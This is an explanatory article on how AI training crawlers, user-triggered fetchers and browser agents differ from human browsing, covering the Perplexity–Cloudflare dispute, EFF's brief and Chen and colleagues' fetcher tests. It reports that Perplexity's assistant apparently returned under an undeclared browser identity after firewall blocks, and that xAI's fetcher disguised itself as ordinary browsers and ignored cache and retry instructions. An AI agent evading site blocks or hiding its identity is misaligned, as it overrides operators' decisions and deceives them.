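# Scraping websites for AI training versus browsing for a user: where the line falls and who bears the cost

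## The kinds of automated visitor a website sees

Web scraping is the automated copying of pages from websites. Search engines have used it since the 1990s to build their indexes, and AI companies now scrape in bulk to collect text for training language models. The same companies also run software that opens pages to answer a question someone has just asked a chatbot, or to carry out a task they have given an AI assistant, such as booking a flight. Some of the companies regard this as ordinary browsing. Many site operators (the volunteer projects, retailers, news publishers and others who run websites and pay for their servers) reply that software read the page, that their servers handled the request, and that the person often never visited the site.

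### What happens when someone opens a page

When a reader clicks a link to a recipe, the browser looks up the site's name in the domain name system, a directory that translates names into IP addresses, the numbers that identify machines on the internet. It then connects to the machine at that address, sets up encryption and sends a request. According to MDN's *Overview of HTTP*, part of the manual Mozilla maintains for web developers, a request contains a verb (usually GET), the path of the page, the protocol version and optional headers, which are labelled lines carrying details such as the reader's preferred language.

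The most important header here is User-Agent, which MDN's *User-Agent* describes as a string that lets a server identify the application, operating system, vendor or version behind a request. Chrome on Linux sends a string containing "Chrome" and "Linux", and Google's search crawler sends one containing "Googlebot/2.1". Almost every browser string starts with "Mozilla/5.0" for historical reasons, and many crawler strings do too, so the two can look much alike. Whoever writes the program chooses the string, and nothing checks it, so a scraper can send Chrome's string and a stranger's script can send Googlebot's.

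MDN defines "user agent" broadly, as any tool that acts on behalf of the user, and gives a search engine's web crawler as one example. The term therefore doesn't help in deciding which programs are really acting for a person.

The server also receives the IP address that the request came from. This is harder to fake than the name, because the server has to send its reply there. The address also shows what kind of network the sender is using, since some ranges belong to home broadband companies and others to data centres that house rented servers.

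The reply begins with a status code (200 for success, 403 for a refusal, 404 for a page that does not exist), followed by headers and then the page itself, an HTML file of text and markup. The page usually needs other files too, such as stylesheets, scripts, images and fonts, and the browser starts fetching these before the HTML has finished downloading, as Copes explains in *Networking and resource loading*. Each file is another request. *Page weight & requests* (2026), which covers 185,271 sites in the second quarter of 2026, puts the typical desktop page at 71 requests and 2.3 megabytes. The number of files matters as well as their size, because each needs its own round trip to the server. In an example from HTTP Archive, a project that tracks how developers build web pages, fifty small images can feel slower to load than a single image twice their combined size.

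Many of these requests never reach the operator's own machine, the origin server. A content delivery network (CDN) stands between a site and its visitors and keeps copies of files in data centres close to them. Cloudflare, one of the largest, has servers in more than 335 cities. If the nearest data centre holds a copy, the CDN sends it straight away (a cache hit). On a cache miss, according to Cloudflare's *What is caching?*, the CDN passes the request to the origin server and stores the answer for the next visitor. Some work typically stays at the origin. Cloudflare's *What is an origin server?* gives the example of checking a login against the site's database of credentials.

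A recipe that a thousand people open this week costs the operator little per reader, because a stored copy can serve most of them. A page from 2009 that nobody has opened for months probably has no stored copy, so the origin server must produce it. Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, reports that AI crawlers favour such rarely read pages (cited in Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026, *Fetch, Read, Reuse*).

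For each request, the operator's log records the time, path, status code, User-Agent string and IP address, but not the purpose of the visit.

### Four kinds of visitor

**Training crawlers** collect pages to train AI models. A company runs them on its own machines, not in response to a reader's question, and their code chooses which addresses to request, typically by following links from pages already collected. Alex Kozak, formerly Google's global copyright policy lead, points out in Techdirt's *Crawlers And Agents And Bots, Oh My* that "crawler" has for decades meant a system that chooses addresses itself and requests them in bulk. A training crawler may take most of a site. The copies go into a corpus, and once the developer has trained a model on it, the site's operator cannot get the text back out. Fox (2026) writes in *Complete Reference On Allowing & Blocking LLM Crawlers* that blocking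 the crawler affects only future training.

**Search crawlers** also copy pages in advance, without a user's request, but the copies go into an index, the stored catalogue that a search engine consults to answer queries. Google says it aims to crawl as many pages as it can on each visit without overwhelming the server. Its crawlers run on thousands of machines in many data centres, so a site's log may show visits from several addresses. They return to update their copies. An ordinary search engine uses the index to provide links that a person may click. An AI search feature can instead write its answer from the indexed pages, and Fox observes that nothing crawls the site at that moment.

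**User-triggered fetchers** run when someone asks a chatbot a question. The system picks a page that may hold the answer, and a program on the AI company's servers requests it. Google says its own fetchers typically make a single request on behalf of a user. Chen and colleagues put test pages on servers they controlled, asked AI services questions about them between September and November 2026, and logged every request that arrived. OpenAI's and Anthropic's fetchers sent a median of one request per question. The median for the fetcher of xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, was six.

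One request is very few compared with the 71 in a typical browser visit. The comparison somewhat understates fetchers' traffic, because the standard test page was a bare 2-kilobyte document and each question named the page to read, whereas an open question can send a fetcher to several sites. The fetched page goes to the model, and the user sees the model's answer. Companies can also reuse the copy. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all answered one user's question from a page that they had fetched for another user.

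Fetchers also reach pages that search crawlers seldom visit. Watanabe and Nakayashiki (2026), in *Do AI Assistants Fetch Empty Pages More?*, studied four weeks of logs from glasp.co, a site with many summaries of YouTube videos. Of the pages that ChatGPT's fetcher requested, 57.8 percent had received no visit from Google's or Microsoft's search crawler in the preceding 28 days. The study covers only one site, made up mostly of obscure pages, and the share would probably be lower on a popular site. A page can also stay in a search index for more than 28 days without another visit.

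Estimates of how much AI bot traffic is fetching differ. *terms.txt* (2026), which proposes a protocol for consent and payment, cites Cloudflare's breakdown of AI crawling in July 2025, in which 79 percent was for training and 17 percent for search. That leaves about 4 percent for everything else, including fetching. Fastly, a rival CDN, put fetchers at about a fifth of its AI bot traffic in mid-2025, according to Chen and colleagues. Both figures are old given how fast fetching is growing. On Cloudflare's network, fetches triggered by questions to AI assistants grew more than 15-fold over 2025.

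A **browser agent** is AI software that operates a real web browser for a user by clicking, typing and scrolling. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) describes how these agents usually work. The software gives a language model the current state of the page, either as the page's underlying structure or as an annotated screenshot. The model chooses an action, a tool carries it out in the browser, and the process repeats with the changed page. In the paper's tests, seven agents booked flights, shopped and wrote forum posts on a specially built website, typically finishing a task within three minutes.

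An agent opens as many pages as its task needs, and since it uses a real browser, it can load scripts and images as a person's browser would. It sends what it sees to the model at every step. It may also have the user's access. *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents* (2025) lists credentials, email accounts, calendars and financial accounts among what an agent can reach, so an agent is the only one of the four kinds of visitor likely to be logged in.

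What a website operator can see depends heavily on where the agent runs. Some agents run in the AI company's data centre, while others run on the user's computer, as a browser extension (Anthropic's Claude for Chrome) or as a whole browser (OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas). A local agent's requests can come from a home connection and carry the User-Agent string of an ordinary browser. Wang and colleagues conclude that the operator then cannot tell the agent from a person by IP address or User-Agent string. Hosted agents can also be hard to identify by User-Agent string. In August 2025 the software developer Simon Willison inspected a request from ChatGPT's agent and found the string of a normal Chrome browser, along with a separate, cryptographically signed header that identified ChatGPT as the source.

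### The names the companies declare

Most large AI companies publish the names of their automated visitors. The table follows the current documentation of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including Google's separate list of user-triggered fetchers. Perplexity's names come from Cloudflare's *Bot reference*. Meta's and Apple's come from *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, 2026), which took those visitors' roles from a community registry.

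| Company | Training | Search | User-triggered fetch | Browser agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPTBot | OAI-SearchBot | ChatGPT-User | none listed |
| Anthropic | ClaudeBot | Claude-SearchBot | Claude-User | Claude-Agent (hosted browsers) |
| Google | Google-Extended (a control name, see below) | Googlebot | Google-NotebookLM and others | Google-Agent (hosted browsers) |
| Perplexity | none listed | PerplexityBot | Perplexity-User | none listed |
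| Meta | Meta-ExternalAgent | none listed | Meta-ExternalFetcher | none listed |
| Apple | Applebot-Extended | Applebot | none listed | none listed |

The companies' own categories do not quite match the four kinds. Google classes Google-Agent, which navigates sites and performs actions, as a user-triggered fetcher, alongside a program that reads pages aloud. OpenAI also runs OAI-AdsBot, which checks the landing pages of adverts submitted to ChatGPT. Two well-known training crawlers come from organisations outside the table. CCBot, from Common Crawl, gathers a general archive of the web, and Bytespider belongs to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The table lists visitors by the names they declare, so it omits xAI, whose fetcher sent the User-Agent strings of ordinary browsers when Chen and colleagues tested it.

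### Access and use

Access means requesting a page, and use means what somebody does with the copy afterwards, such as training a model on it, indexing it or answering a question from it. A person reading in a browser hardly notices the difference, because the browser fetches the page, displays it, and keeps at most a private copy. AI companies separate access from use in several ways.

A single visit can serve more than one use. OpenAI says that if a site allows both GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot, it may use the results of one crawl for both training and search. Google-Extended is a name that site operators can write in their rules to limit some uses of their pages by Google's generative models. It is not a visitor, and it does not change what Googlebot requests.

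A single use, such as training, can also draw on pages collected by several visitors. A website operator who blocks GPTBot may still supply OpenAI with training text, because major AI companies, including OpenAI, train on data from Common Crawl's archive, according to the advertising trade publication PPC Land. A use may require no new visit, as when a service answers one user's question from a copy of a page it fetched for another.

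The distinction between the load on a server and the use of the text matters because an operator may object to only one. A volunteer project with free content may not mind what a company does with its text but mind very much if the requests slow its server. A newspaper with ample servers may object only to how its text is used. A server or CDN can refuse access, but once a visitor has copied the text, the operator can only state a wish about its use or go to court.

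A training crawler's visits do not count as a person's browsing, since no person asked for the page. An agent that clicks through a shop in the user's own browser comes close. User-triggered fetchers are harder to classify, and the companies disagree about them. OpenAI says that the rules in robots.txt, the public file in which a site states which automated visitors may request which pages, may not apply to ChatGPT-User, because a user starts the visit. Anthropic says that its bots, including Claude-User, honour the file. The file cannot block visitors that ignore it.

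The second question is who pays. Every visit adds to the operator's server load or CDN fees, while income from advertising, subscriptions or donations usually depends on human visitors. Cloudflare now lets operators charge AI companies for each crawl, but as Wang and colleagues point out, operators can only bill for AI visitors they detect.

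## The argument that fetching a page for a person is not scraping

Those who say fetchers and browser agents are just another way of browsing argue that people may delegate to software anything they may do on the web themselves. The argument has three steps.

1. A person may read a public web page with whatever software they like.
2. An assistant that opens a page for that person makes only the request that the person would have made.
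3. The assistant therefore needs no permission beyond what the person already has.

Hardly anyone disputes that people may choose their own software. Readers switch off images, block advertisements and have pages read aloud, and few site operators expect to approve each choice. A commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, extended this reasoning to AI. The commenter argued that people may request a page and may install an ad blocker that alters it before they see it, then asked why the law would treat a language model differently from Firefox when someone uses it to summarise a page because it has too many pop-ups.

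The last stage is bigger than it looks, because an ad blocker works on a page its user has already opened and usually causes fewer requests, while an assistant may open pages its user has never heard of. Most of the disagreement is therefore about whether the assistant makes only the requests the person would have made.

### Perplexity, Google and the Electronic Frontier Foundation

Perplexity, which runs an AI answer engine, made this argument in August 2025. In its example, someone asks for recent restaurant reviews, and the assistant fetches the relevant pages at that moment and summarises them (Montti, *Perplexity Says Cloudflare Is Blocking Legitimate AI Assistants*). Perplexity said that it did not store or index pages ahead of time, and did not keep the fetched pages or train models on them. This can only describe its fetcher, since Perplexity also runs a search crawler, PerplexityBot.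 It warned that treating such assistants as malicious bots would "criminalize email clients and web browsers" and make people's access to the web depend on whether an infrastructure company approved of their software (Harrison, 2025, *Debating The Open Internet*).

Google applies the same reasoning to its own programs. Its ordinary crawlers obey robots.txt when they crawl automatically, but its user-triggered fetchers generally ignore the file because, Google says, a user requested the fetch. Most of the fetchers on Google's list load an address that somebody has supplied. One previews links that people send in chat messages, another reads pages aloud, and the fetcher for NotebookLM, a research tool, loads pages that a user has named as sources. Montti thought Perplexity's comparison with Google was loose because Google's fetchers served purposes such as text-to-speech and site verification.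 The comparison is closer now that the list includes Google-Agent, which has to choose many of the addresses itself.

The fullest version of this argument comes from Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity over Comet, a browser with a built-in assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. On 8 April 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, filed a brief supporting Perplexity, joined by Mozilla, the research group EleutherAI and two other organisations. The *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) begins by describing how Comet works. Comet has three parts: an ordinary browser on the user's computer, an assistant inside that browser, and AI models on Perplexity's servers. The browser requests a product page from Amazon and displays it. If the user asks for help, the assistant reads the displayed page and sends the user's instruction, with some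 information about the page, to Perplexity's servers, which work out the next action. The browser then continues from the user's computer. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon directly, and they never receive the user's password, which Comet stores only on the user's computer.

EFF concludes that the user visits Amazon and that Perplexity only supplies the tool. In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, took the same view of Amazon's anti-hacking claim (McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). It left that ruling in place the next month (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

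In the same brief, EFF also makes the much broader argument that a public web page has no gate, so nobody needs authorization to open one, by hand or by script. EFF uses this to defend scraping itself, with examples including search engines, the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine and an investigation in which ProPublica, a news organisation, scraped Amazon's listings and found that its ranking of products by price hid the best deals from many customers. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Knight First Amendment Institute argue similarly in the ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) that automated research tools mostly do what a person could do by hand. They quote a federal court that compared scraping to using a tape recorder instead of taking written notes.

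If that broader argument is right, it doesn't matter whether a person asked for the page, and a fetcher needs no special defence. Anyone who thinks a training crawler should have permission but an assistant needs none can rely only on the argument that the assistant acts for the user.

### Cloudflare against Perplexity

Perplexity was answering an accusation made in *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*, by Corral, Singhal and colleagues, which Cloudflare published on 4 August 2025. Some Cloudflare customers had complained that Perplexity still seemed able to read their pages after they had blocked it. They had barred it in robots.txt and set firewall rules to refuse requests made under either of its declared names, PerplexityBot and Perplexity-User. Cloudflare confirmed that the blocks were working on those pages, then ran its own tests.

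Cloudflare's staff bought several new domains that no search engine had indexed and nobody could have found by browsing. Each had a robots.txt file barring all automated visitors, and firewall rules against Perplexity's declared programs. The staff then asked Perplexity questions about the domains and received detailed answers about their contents. According to Corral and colleagues, when a declared program was blocked, another visited under the name of an ordinary browser, from addresses outside Perplexity's published list. When Cloudflare blocked that one too, Perplexity answered from other websites, and the answers were vaguer.

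Cloudflare also estimated that its network received 20 to 25 million requests a day under the declared name Perplexity-User, and 3 to 6 million a day from the undeclared visitor, across tens of thousands of domains. It said only that it had recognised the undeclared traffic using a combination of machine learning and network signals.

The staff ran the same test on ChatGPT. Its fetcher read robots.txt and stopped. When they removed the rule and served it a block page instead, it stopped again, and no other visitor followed. OpenAI does not promise in its current documentation that the fetcher will always stop. Cloudflare then took Perplexity off its list of verified bots and added the undeclared visitor's signature to a blocking rule that all its customers can use, including those who pay nothing.

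Perplexity's spokesman, Jesse Dwyer, first told TechCrunch that Cloudflare's post was a "sales pitch", that its screenshots showed no access to any content, and that the bot "isn't even ours", CyberScoop reported. In a longer reply, quoted in Daring Fireball's *Cloudflare* (2025), Perplexity said that Cloudflare had either wanted publicity or mistaken 3 to 6 million daily requests from BrowserBase, a company that runs browsers in the cloud for its customers, for Perplexity's own. Perplexity said that it used BrowserBase only occasionally, for specialised tasks amounting to fewer than 45,000 requests a day, according to TechRadar's *Perplexity hits back after Cloudflare slams its online scraping tools*. It admitted only to being one of BrowserBase's customers and said the rest of the traffic was not its own, though Harrison reads this as an admission that the bot was Perplexity's after all.

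The BrowserBase explanation could account for most of the volume. Cloudflare's lowest estimate is more than 60 times Perplexity's figure, and a signature that matched BrowserBase's browsers in general would also have counted its other customers' traffic. Outsiders cannot check this because Cloudflare did not publish its method in detail.

The visits to the test domains are harder to explain away. Only Cloudflare's staff knew of the domains, so it is hard to see what else besides the questions put to Perplexity would have led an undeclared browser there, whichever company ran it. Daring Fireball objected that Perplexity's reply did not address the charge that it used a false name once sites blocked its own names. Harrison recounts an earlier complaint of the same kind, from June 2024, by a site owner who barred Perplexity in robots.txt, still got a summary of his article from it, and found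 visits in his logs from a browser that did not give Perplexity's name.

Cloudflare's claim that it had found a crawler is more doubtful. In *Perplexity AI is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*, a Tildes discussion of the post, one participant replied that the testers had asked about a particular site and the assistant had looked at it, as a user-triggered fetcher is meant to do. Another pointed out that Cloudflare could have checked whether any visits came before the questions, which would have been a sign of crawling. Cloudflare did not report such a check. On the published evidence, Perplexity was probably fetching pages for users, as it said, but was probably also concealing that the requests were its own.

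The argument from delegation supports ignoring robots.txt but not evading a firewall. A reader's browser never consults robots.txt, so a program that stands in for the reader has a fair claim to skip it too. But an operator can use a firewall to refuse a browser. As one Hacker News commenter put it, the visitor makes a request, and the server fulfils it or doesn't, as the operator sees fit. If the assistant has the same standing as the person it works for, the operator can turn it away too, and delegation doesn't justify coming back under another name.

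The two sides were not far apart on whether software can act for a person. Cloudflare's later post *Building an open Agentic Internet* describes the new kind of program as "truly a user's agent". In *Billions of agents, one internet*, Browserbase accepts that agents will have to identify themselves if the web is to stay open, but expects them to do so only if site operators don't then punish them indiscriminately. That condition is hard to meet because a fetcher that identifies itself is easy to block, and Perplexity's declared fetcher was blocked.

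### Objections, and the replies to them

Site operators' first complaint is that nobody sees the page. One critic quoted by Harrison says an agent will not see or click any advertisements, sign up for a newsletter or "buy the website owner a coffee". The usual reply is that people with ad blockers don't see the advertisements either. Reader modes strip a page down to its text, and screen readers, which read pages aloud for blind users, skip the visual design. EFF warns that if operators could forbid any tool that changes how people experience a site, they could forbid screen readers and password managers. It mentions a legal threat that Facebook sent in 2020 to the developers of Friendly Social Browser, which changed how people experienced Facebook.

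These examples show that a reader doesn't owe a site a look at its advertisements, but they are less convincing as an analogy for AI summaries. A screen reader passes on the author's own words, and its user has come to the page. Someone who blocks advertisements can still subscribe, leave a comment or come back tomorrow, while someone who reads a chatbot's summary may not notice which site it came from. One Hacker News commenter also countered that if readers are free to refuse the advertisements that pay for a site, its operator is free to refuse those readers.

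The summary may also replace the visit. A publisher quoted by Harrison says that each time Perplexity fetches a page to answer a question, the user becomes less likely to visit the site. Sites may lose advertising income as a result, but hidde.blog's *Filtered open web* focuses more on the risk that people who stop visiting sites will see the web only through an opaque system. Similarly, a participant in the Tildes discussion was happy with reader modes, blocked scripts and eccentric browsers, but objected to large companies placing themselves between every site and its readers.

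Replacing a visit is not wrong in itself, though. A Hacker News commenter observed that anyone may see a film and describe the whole plot online, whatever the film's seller would prefer. Price comparison sites have always sent some shoppers elsewhere. EFF cites an estimate by the legal scholar Charles Duan that consumers pay an extra $7.3 billion a year because airlines such as Southwest have been able to undermine fare comparison services. So an operator's loss is not enough to show that a fetch was improper. But this defence is now a case for letting people have summaries and comparisons, and no longer depends on the assistant being a kind of browser.

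Another complaint concerns the number of requests. One Hacker News commenter said that an assistant asked for the site's current stories opens the page the person would have opened, but one asked whether polar bears are always white may open four to six sites, most of which the person might never have visited. Others compared assistants to personal shoppers. One shopper sent by a busy customer does a store no harm, but 10,000 who come at once just to check prices will keep buyers out. Someone replied that the store could publish its prices so that nobody would need to send a shopper. That would work for a list of prices, but not for an archive of a million articles, where people want the pages themselves.

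A site operator in the same thread asked what stops a company from keeping a page he had barred to scrapers and using it in its next training run. Another commenter thought this would be easy to detect by publishing a page at an address that appears nowhere else, asking the assistant to open it, and checking whether the text later turns up in a model. Someone else doubted that being caught would hurt the company much. Perplexity says it doesn't train on fetched pages, but an operator can't check that from a server log. Even a company that doesn't train on the page may reuse its copy to answer other people, as some already do, whereas a browser's copies serve only its own user. This reuse saves the operator's server some work, but it also means the company keeps a small collection of other people's pages.

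### Five tests

The objections concern different features of a visit, so one can apply when another does not. Five questions distinguish the objections.

**Who starts the visit?** A fetch is delegated only if a person asked for it. There is reasonable evidence that people start most fetches. Cloudflare reported that in July 2025 traffic from both ChatGPT-User and Perplexity-User rose and fell daily, as one would expect if it followed people's waking hours. But the person's role in starting a visit varies. They can name a page, ask a question and let the software choose the pages, or schedule the visit and forget about it.

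The number of pages an AI system fetches for a person should be compared with the number that person would have opened, and a site's operator cares about the count for their own site.

EFF's reasoning depends on Comet sending its requests from the user's own computer. The fetcher that Cloudflare tested runs on servers, so EFF's conclusion does not carry over to it, even though Perplexity makes both. Comet also relies partly on servers. The Ninth Circuit noted, in a passage that ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026) reproduces, that the assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on how to navigate the site.

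Courts have struggled with this kind of question before. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, recalls two cases that support different answers. In one, the court held that customers of Cablevision's remote video-recording service made the copies, because they pressed the button. In the other, Ticketmaster won against RMG, which, as Goldman understands it, gave ticket brokers software for buying scarce seats and relayed their requests through its own addresses.

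After answering the user, the company may keep nothing, keep a copy of the page to reuse for other people, or add the page to a permanent collection.

Delegation covers using the copy of a fetched page to answer the person who asked, but not to answer others, build an index or train a model, because that person did not request those uses.

### Five cases

| Case | Who starts it | Pages | Where the software runs | What the company keeps | Use |
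|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One page summarised on request | A person, who names the page | One | AI company's servers or the user's browser | Perhaps a reusable copy | An answer for that person |
| Research task | A person; the software picks the pages | 300, on one site or many | AI company's servers | Text for the task, perhaps reusable copies | A report for that person |
| Daily price check | A person once, then a timer | One a day for each product | Either | A record of prices | An alert or comparison |
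| Purchase in the user's account | A person | As many as the order needs | User's computer or a hosted browser | Perhaps screenshots or page data | An order |
| Training crawl | The company | As many as it can collect | The company's servers | The whole collection | Training a model |

Fetching a single page to summarize it is the closest to ordinary browsing, because a person has asked for that page and the site receives one request. The request comes from a company's server, but that seems minor here, since Google's Read Aloud works the same way and few people would call it scraping. The argument can fail if the company keeps the copy to answer other people's questions, or if the site refuses the request and the company tries again under a disguised identity.

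The research task is much harder to classify because its load depends on where the pages come from. Fetching 300 bare pages takes about as many requests as four ordinary page views on a desktop computer, and no operator will notice if the pages come from 300 different sites. If they all come from one small archive, its origin server will probably do much of the work, and the operator will see something very like a crawl. The task also resembles a crawl in that the software chose the addresses itself. A person started it, but that person would not have opened 300 pages and will probably read only the finished report. The argument from delegation gets weaker with each additional page fetched from a single site.

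Nobody is at the screen when the daily price check runs, but that doesn't seem to defeat the argument that the page is fetched for a person. Google classes its Feedfetcher, which collects news feeds, as user-triggered, though publishers issue feeds for software to collect. A shopper watching one product makes 365 requests a year, the same as if they checked the page by hand every day. A retailer watching 10,000 of a competitor's products makes 3.65 million. EFF lists such monitoring among the common business uses of automated browsing, and perhaps it should be lawful, but no employee would otherwise have opened those pages one by one. The site's operator may also object more to the price comparison than to the load on its servers. EFF notes that Amazon's own shopping assistant, Rufus, covers only products sold on Amazon.

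Buying through a user's account differs from the other cases because an account is not a public page. The user is there by arrangement with the shop, and the question is whether they may bring an agent. The shop still gets its sale, but some physical stores turn away shoppers sent by delivery services, who also bring paying orders, because the stores want to deal with customers themselves or control the quality of what arrives. Where the software runs matters more here than for a public page. Comet stores the password only on the user's computer, while a hosted browser keeps the user's logged-in session open on a machine that someone else controls.

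The argument does not cover training crawls. No person asked for the pages, and the company keeps them all for a use that no reader requested. To defend such a crawl, a company needs the broader claim that public pages are open to any visitor, automated or not. The same is true if a company fetches a page for a user and later adds it to a training set, because someone who asked for a summary of a recipe did not ask the company to train a model on it.

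## What AI services do with the pages they fetch for users

In the autumn of 2026, Chen and colleagues ran tests on their own servers to check part of the claim that an AI assistant does only what its user's browser would have done. They compare assistants with three older kinds of software. An assistant fetches a page when one person wants it, as a browser does. It then rewrites the page for the model, much as data-saving services shrank pages for people on slow connections. It may also keep its copy and use it to answer other people, as a shared cache does.

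### How the tests worked

The researchers built two websites with the same pages. One was behind Cloudflare, with caching turned off so that every request reached their own server, and the other had no CDN. The pages contained unguessable codes, and the researchers asked each AI service for one of the codes on a named page, so a correct answer meant that the model had received text from that page. Every address also included a tag for the service being tested, so the researchers could tell which service a request came from, whatever name the visitor gave.

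Most of the results come from the companies' APIs, which let other software send questions to a model. The team tested OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and xAI's Grok 4.3. Google's Gemini often failed to read the test pages, sometimes after downloading them in full, so it appears in only a few tests. A researcher also typed questions into ten chatbot apps, including ChatGPT, Perplexity and DeepSeek, using free accounts.

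The team ran most tests at least three times and spent about $400 on API fees. The results cover particular models at one point in time, and paying subscribers to the apps may get different results. A company might also treat a well-known newspaper's site differently from a new, unknown domain.

### Fetching

When the question named the page, OpenAI's and Anthropic's services each sent a median of one request, no more than a person would have sent by opening it. But in *Are LLM Web Search Engines Sustainable?* (2026), which Chen and colleagues cite, Sayyid-Ali, Khan and Bhatti found that a single question can trigger 10 to 40 fetches. Some supply the answer while others only help the software explore, and a server can't tell them apart. Chen and colleagues suggest a header that would mark each request as essential or exploratory, so that an overloaded site could delay the exploratory ones.

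xAI's fetcher sent a median of six overlapping requests for the same page, which is harder to reconcile with browsing. A browser also sends many requests at once, but for the different files that make up a page. Over the whole study, xAI sent 8,286 requests from 7,774 addresses on about 1,260 networks, with the User-Agent strings of Safari or Chrome on a Mac. The researchers looked up who owned the networks behind 100 of these requests, chosen at random. Internet and phone companies owned the networks behind 62 of them and hosting firms those behind the other 38, though many telecoms companies also sell hosting. By contrast, OpenAI's requests all came from one Microsoft network, and Anthropic's came from networks belonging to Google and Amazon. A site operator reading the log would probably mistake xAI's six requests for six unrelated people opening the same page at the same moment.

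The researchers also made their sites fail on purpose and counted the requests each question produced. For the endless redirect, they counted the redirects each fetcher followed.

| What the site returned | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server error (500) | 3 to 8 | 1 | 5 to 7 |
| Refusal or missing page (403 or 404) | 1 | 1 | 4 to 14 |
| Endless redirect | 1 | 9 | 57 to 77 |

When a browser shows an error page, the user decides whether to try again. Anthropic's fetcher does not retry, which spares the site extra requests but means a temporary error can leave a page out of the answer. OpenAI's fetcher retries after a server error, as a person might.

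A busy server can also send a Retry-After header, which specifies how long a client should wait before trying again. When the researchers sent one with a ten-second wait, no service waited that long and then retried. OpenAI's fetcher retried early, Anthropic's did not retry, and xAI's sent its usual batch of requests. The HTTP standards don't require clients to comply, but retrying early adds requests when the site can least handle them, and does so for every user whose question leads there.

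Chen and colleagues also report that OpenAI and xAI do not honour robots.txt, but their evidence is indirect. The file on both test sites allowed every visitor to open every page, so no fetcher could have broken its rules. The researchers relied instead on which fetchers requested the file. Anthropic's fetcher had requested it within the hour before 99.9 percent of its page requests, but the researchers never saw OpenAI's fetcher request it. A fetcher that never requests the file can't follow its rules unless it gets them from another of the company's crawlers.

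The evidence on xAI is weaker still, because the researchers could not tag requests for robots.txt and xAI's fetcher identifies itself as a browser. They could not have distinguished its request for the file from anyone else's. The OpenAI result fits the company's statement that the file may not apply to ChatGPT-User, but not Cloudflare's August 2025 test, in which ChatGPT's fetcher read the file and stopped. OpenAI has probably changed its practice since then, although the API may also behave differently from the app.

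### Reading

To find out whether fetchers run the scripts on a page, the researchers made five versions of one page. The plain version had five codes in ordinary text, and every service returned them all. The other four versions had only the first code in ordinary text and the rest inside scripts or blocks of data, and no service returned any code but the first. One of these versions kept the other codes in a separate script file, which no fetcher requested, not even xAI's, which identifies itself as a browser.

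The services also missed text that they could have read without running any code. About 40 percent of the popular homepages the researchers checked describe their contents to search engines in a block of data called JSON-LD. The researchers placed codes in such a block, but the codes never appeared in an answer. The fetchers probably strip out everything inside script tags before passing the page to the model.

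A fetcher that runs no scripts uses little bandwidth. Chen and colleagues put the median public homepage at 158 kilobytes, presumably without its images and scripts. That is about a fifteenth of the 2.3 megabytes a browser typically downloads for a desktop page, and even six copies come to less than one megabyte. The comparison somewhat understates fetchers' relative load on a site's own server, because images and scripts are the files a CDN can most easily serve from stored copies. If the server has to build the page from a database, it does the same work for a fetcher as for a browser.

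A fetcher that runs no scripts also doesn't load advertisements delivered by scripts or register on visitor counters that rely on them. Chen and colleagues did not test advertisements. One written directly into the page's text might well reach the model, though it is unclear what that would be worth to the advertiser. Some people browse with scripts switched off, so this alone doesn't put a fetcher outside the range of ordinary browsing. But those people chose that setting themselves, whereas the AI company chose it for all its users.

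This result doesn't extend to browser agents, which can run a page's scripts and were not part of the study. For example, OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* describes a browser in which the user and ChatGPT see the same page, so the user may see the advertisements.

Some of what a site sends goes unused. OpenAI's fetcher downloaded Markdown, XML, CSV and Word files from the test sites, then reported that it couldn't use them. When the researchers served the same file under five type labels, OpenAI accepted it under two and rejected it under three, so the label alone determined the result. On public sites, OpenAI rejected 98 percent of XML files. Anthropic and xAI could read all eight formats on the test sites.

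xAI's service reads only the first half megabyte of a page, but its fetcher downloads the whole page, usually several times. If it downloaded a 2-megabyte page six times, the site would send 12 megabytes and the service would read only half a megabyte. Unlike someone who stops partway through a long page, a Grok user gets no sign that the rest is missing.

Reading a page can cost far more than sending it. AI companies charge for API use by the token, a small piece of text, and a 2-megabyte page came to about 760,000 tokens with Anthropic's basic tool. With a newer tool that lets the model run code on the page, one question about a 128-kilobyte page cost the researchers about $4. The customer pays this money to the AI company, and the site gets a share only if it has arranged to charge for access.

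### Reusing a page for other people

The researchers tested for reuse with pairs of questions. The first question made a service fetch a page. Minutes later, a different customer asked the same service for a different code on that page. If the answer was correct and the log showed no new request, the service had answered from a stored copy.

In the API tests, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reused a page fetched for one customer to answer another in every completed trial, even when the second customer's question came from a different country. The apps varied more. ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral's app answered a second person from the copy fetched for the first in all three runs, and Grok did so in two of three. Gemini reused a page only for the same user. DeepSeek, Qwen and Meta AI fetched the page again every time, so an assistant can evidently work without sharing copies between users.

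Websites can use the standard Cache-Control header to tell visitors how long they may keep a copy of a page. Its instructions include "no-store" (keep no copy), "private" (keep a copy only for this user) and "max-age=60" (treat the copy as fresh for a minute). Chen and colleagues tried 19 settings. OpenAI reused each page for about half an hour under all of them, and xAI never fetched a page again during the 80-minute test. Anthropic also ignored the header until mid-October, when it began to fetch no-store pages afresh for each question, though it continued to reuse pages marked private. Anthropic's change suggests that a company can follow the header without new technology if it decides to.

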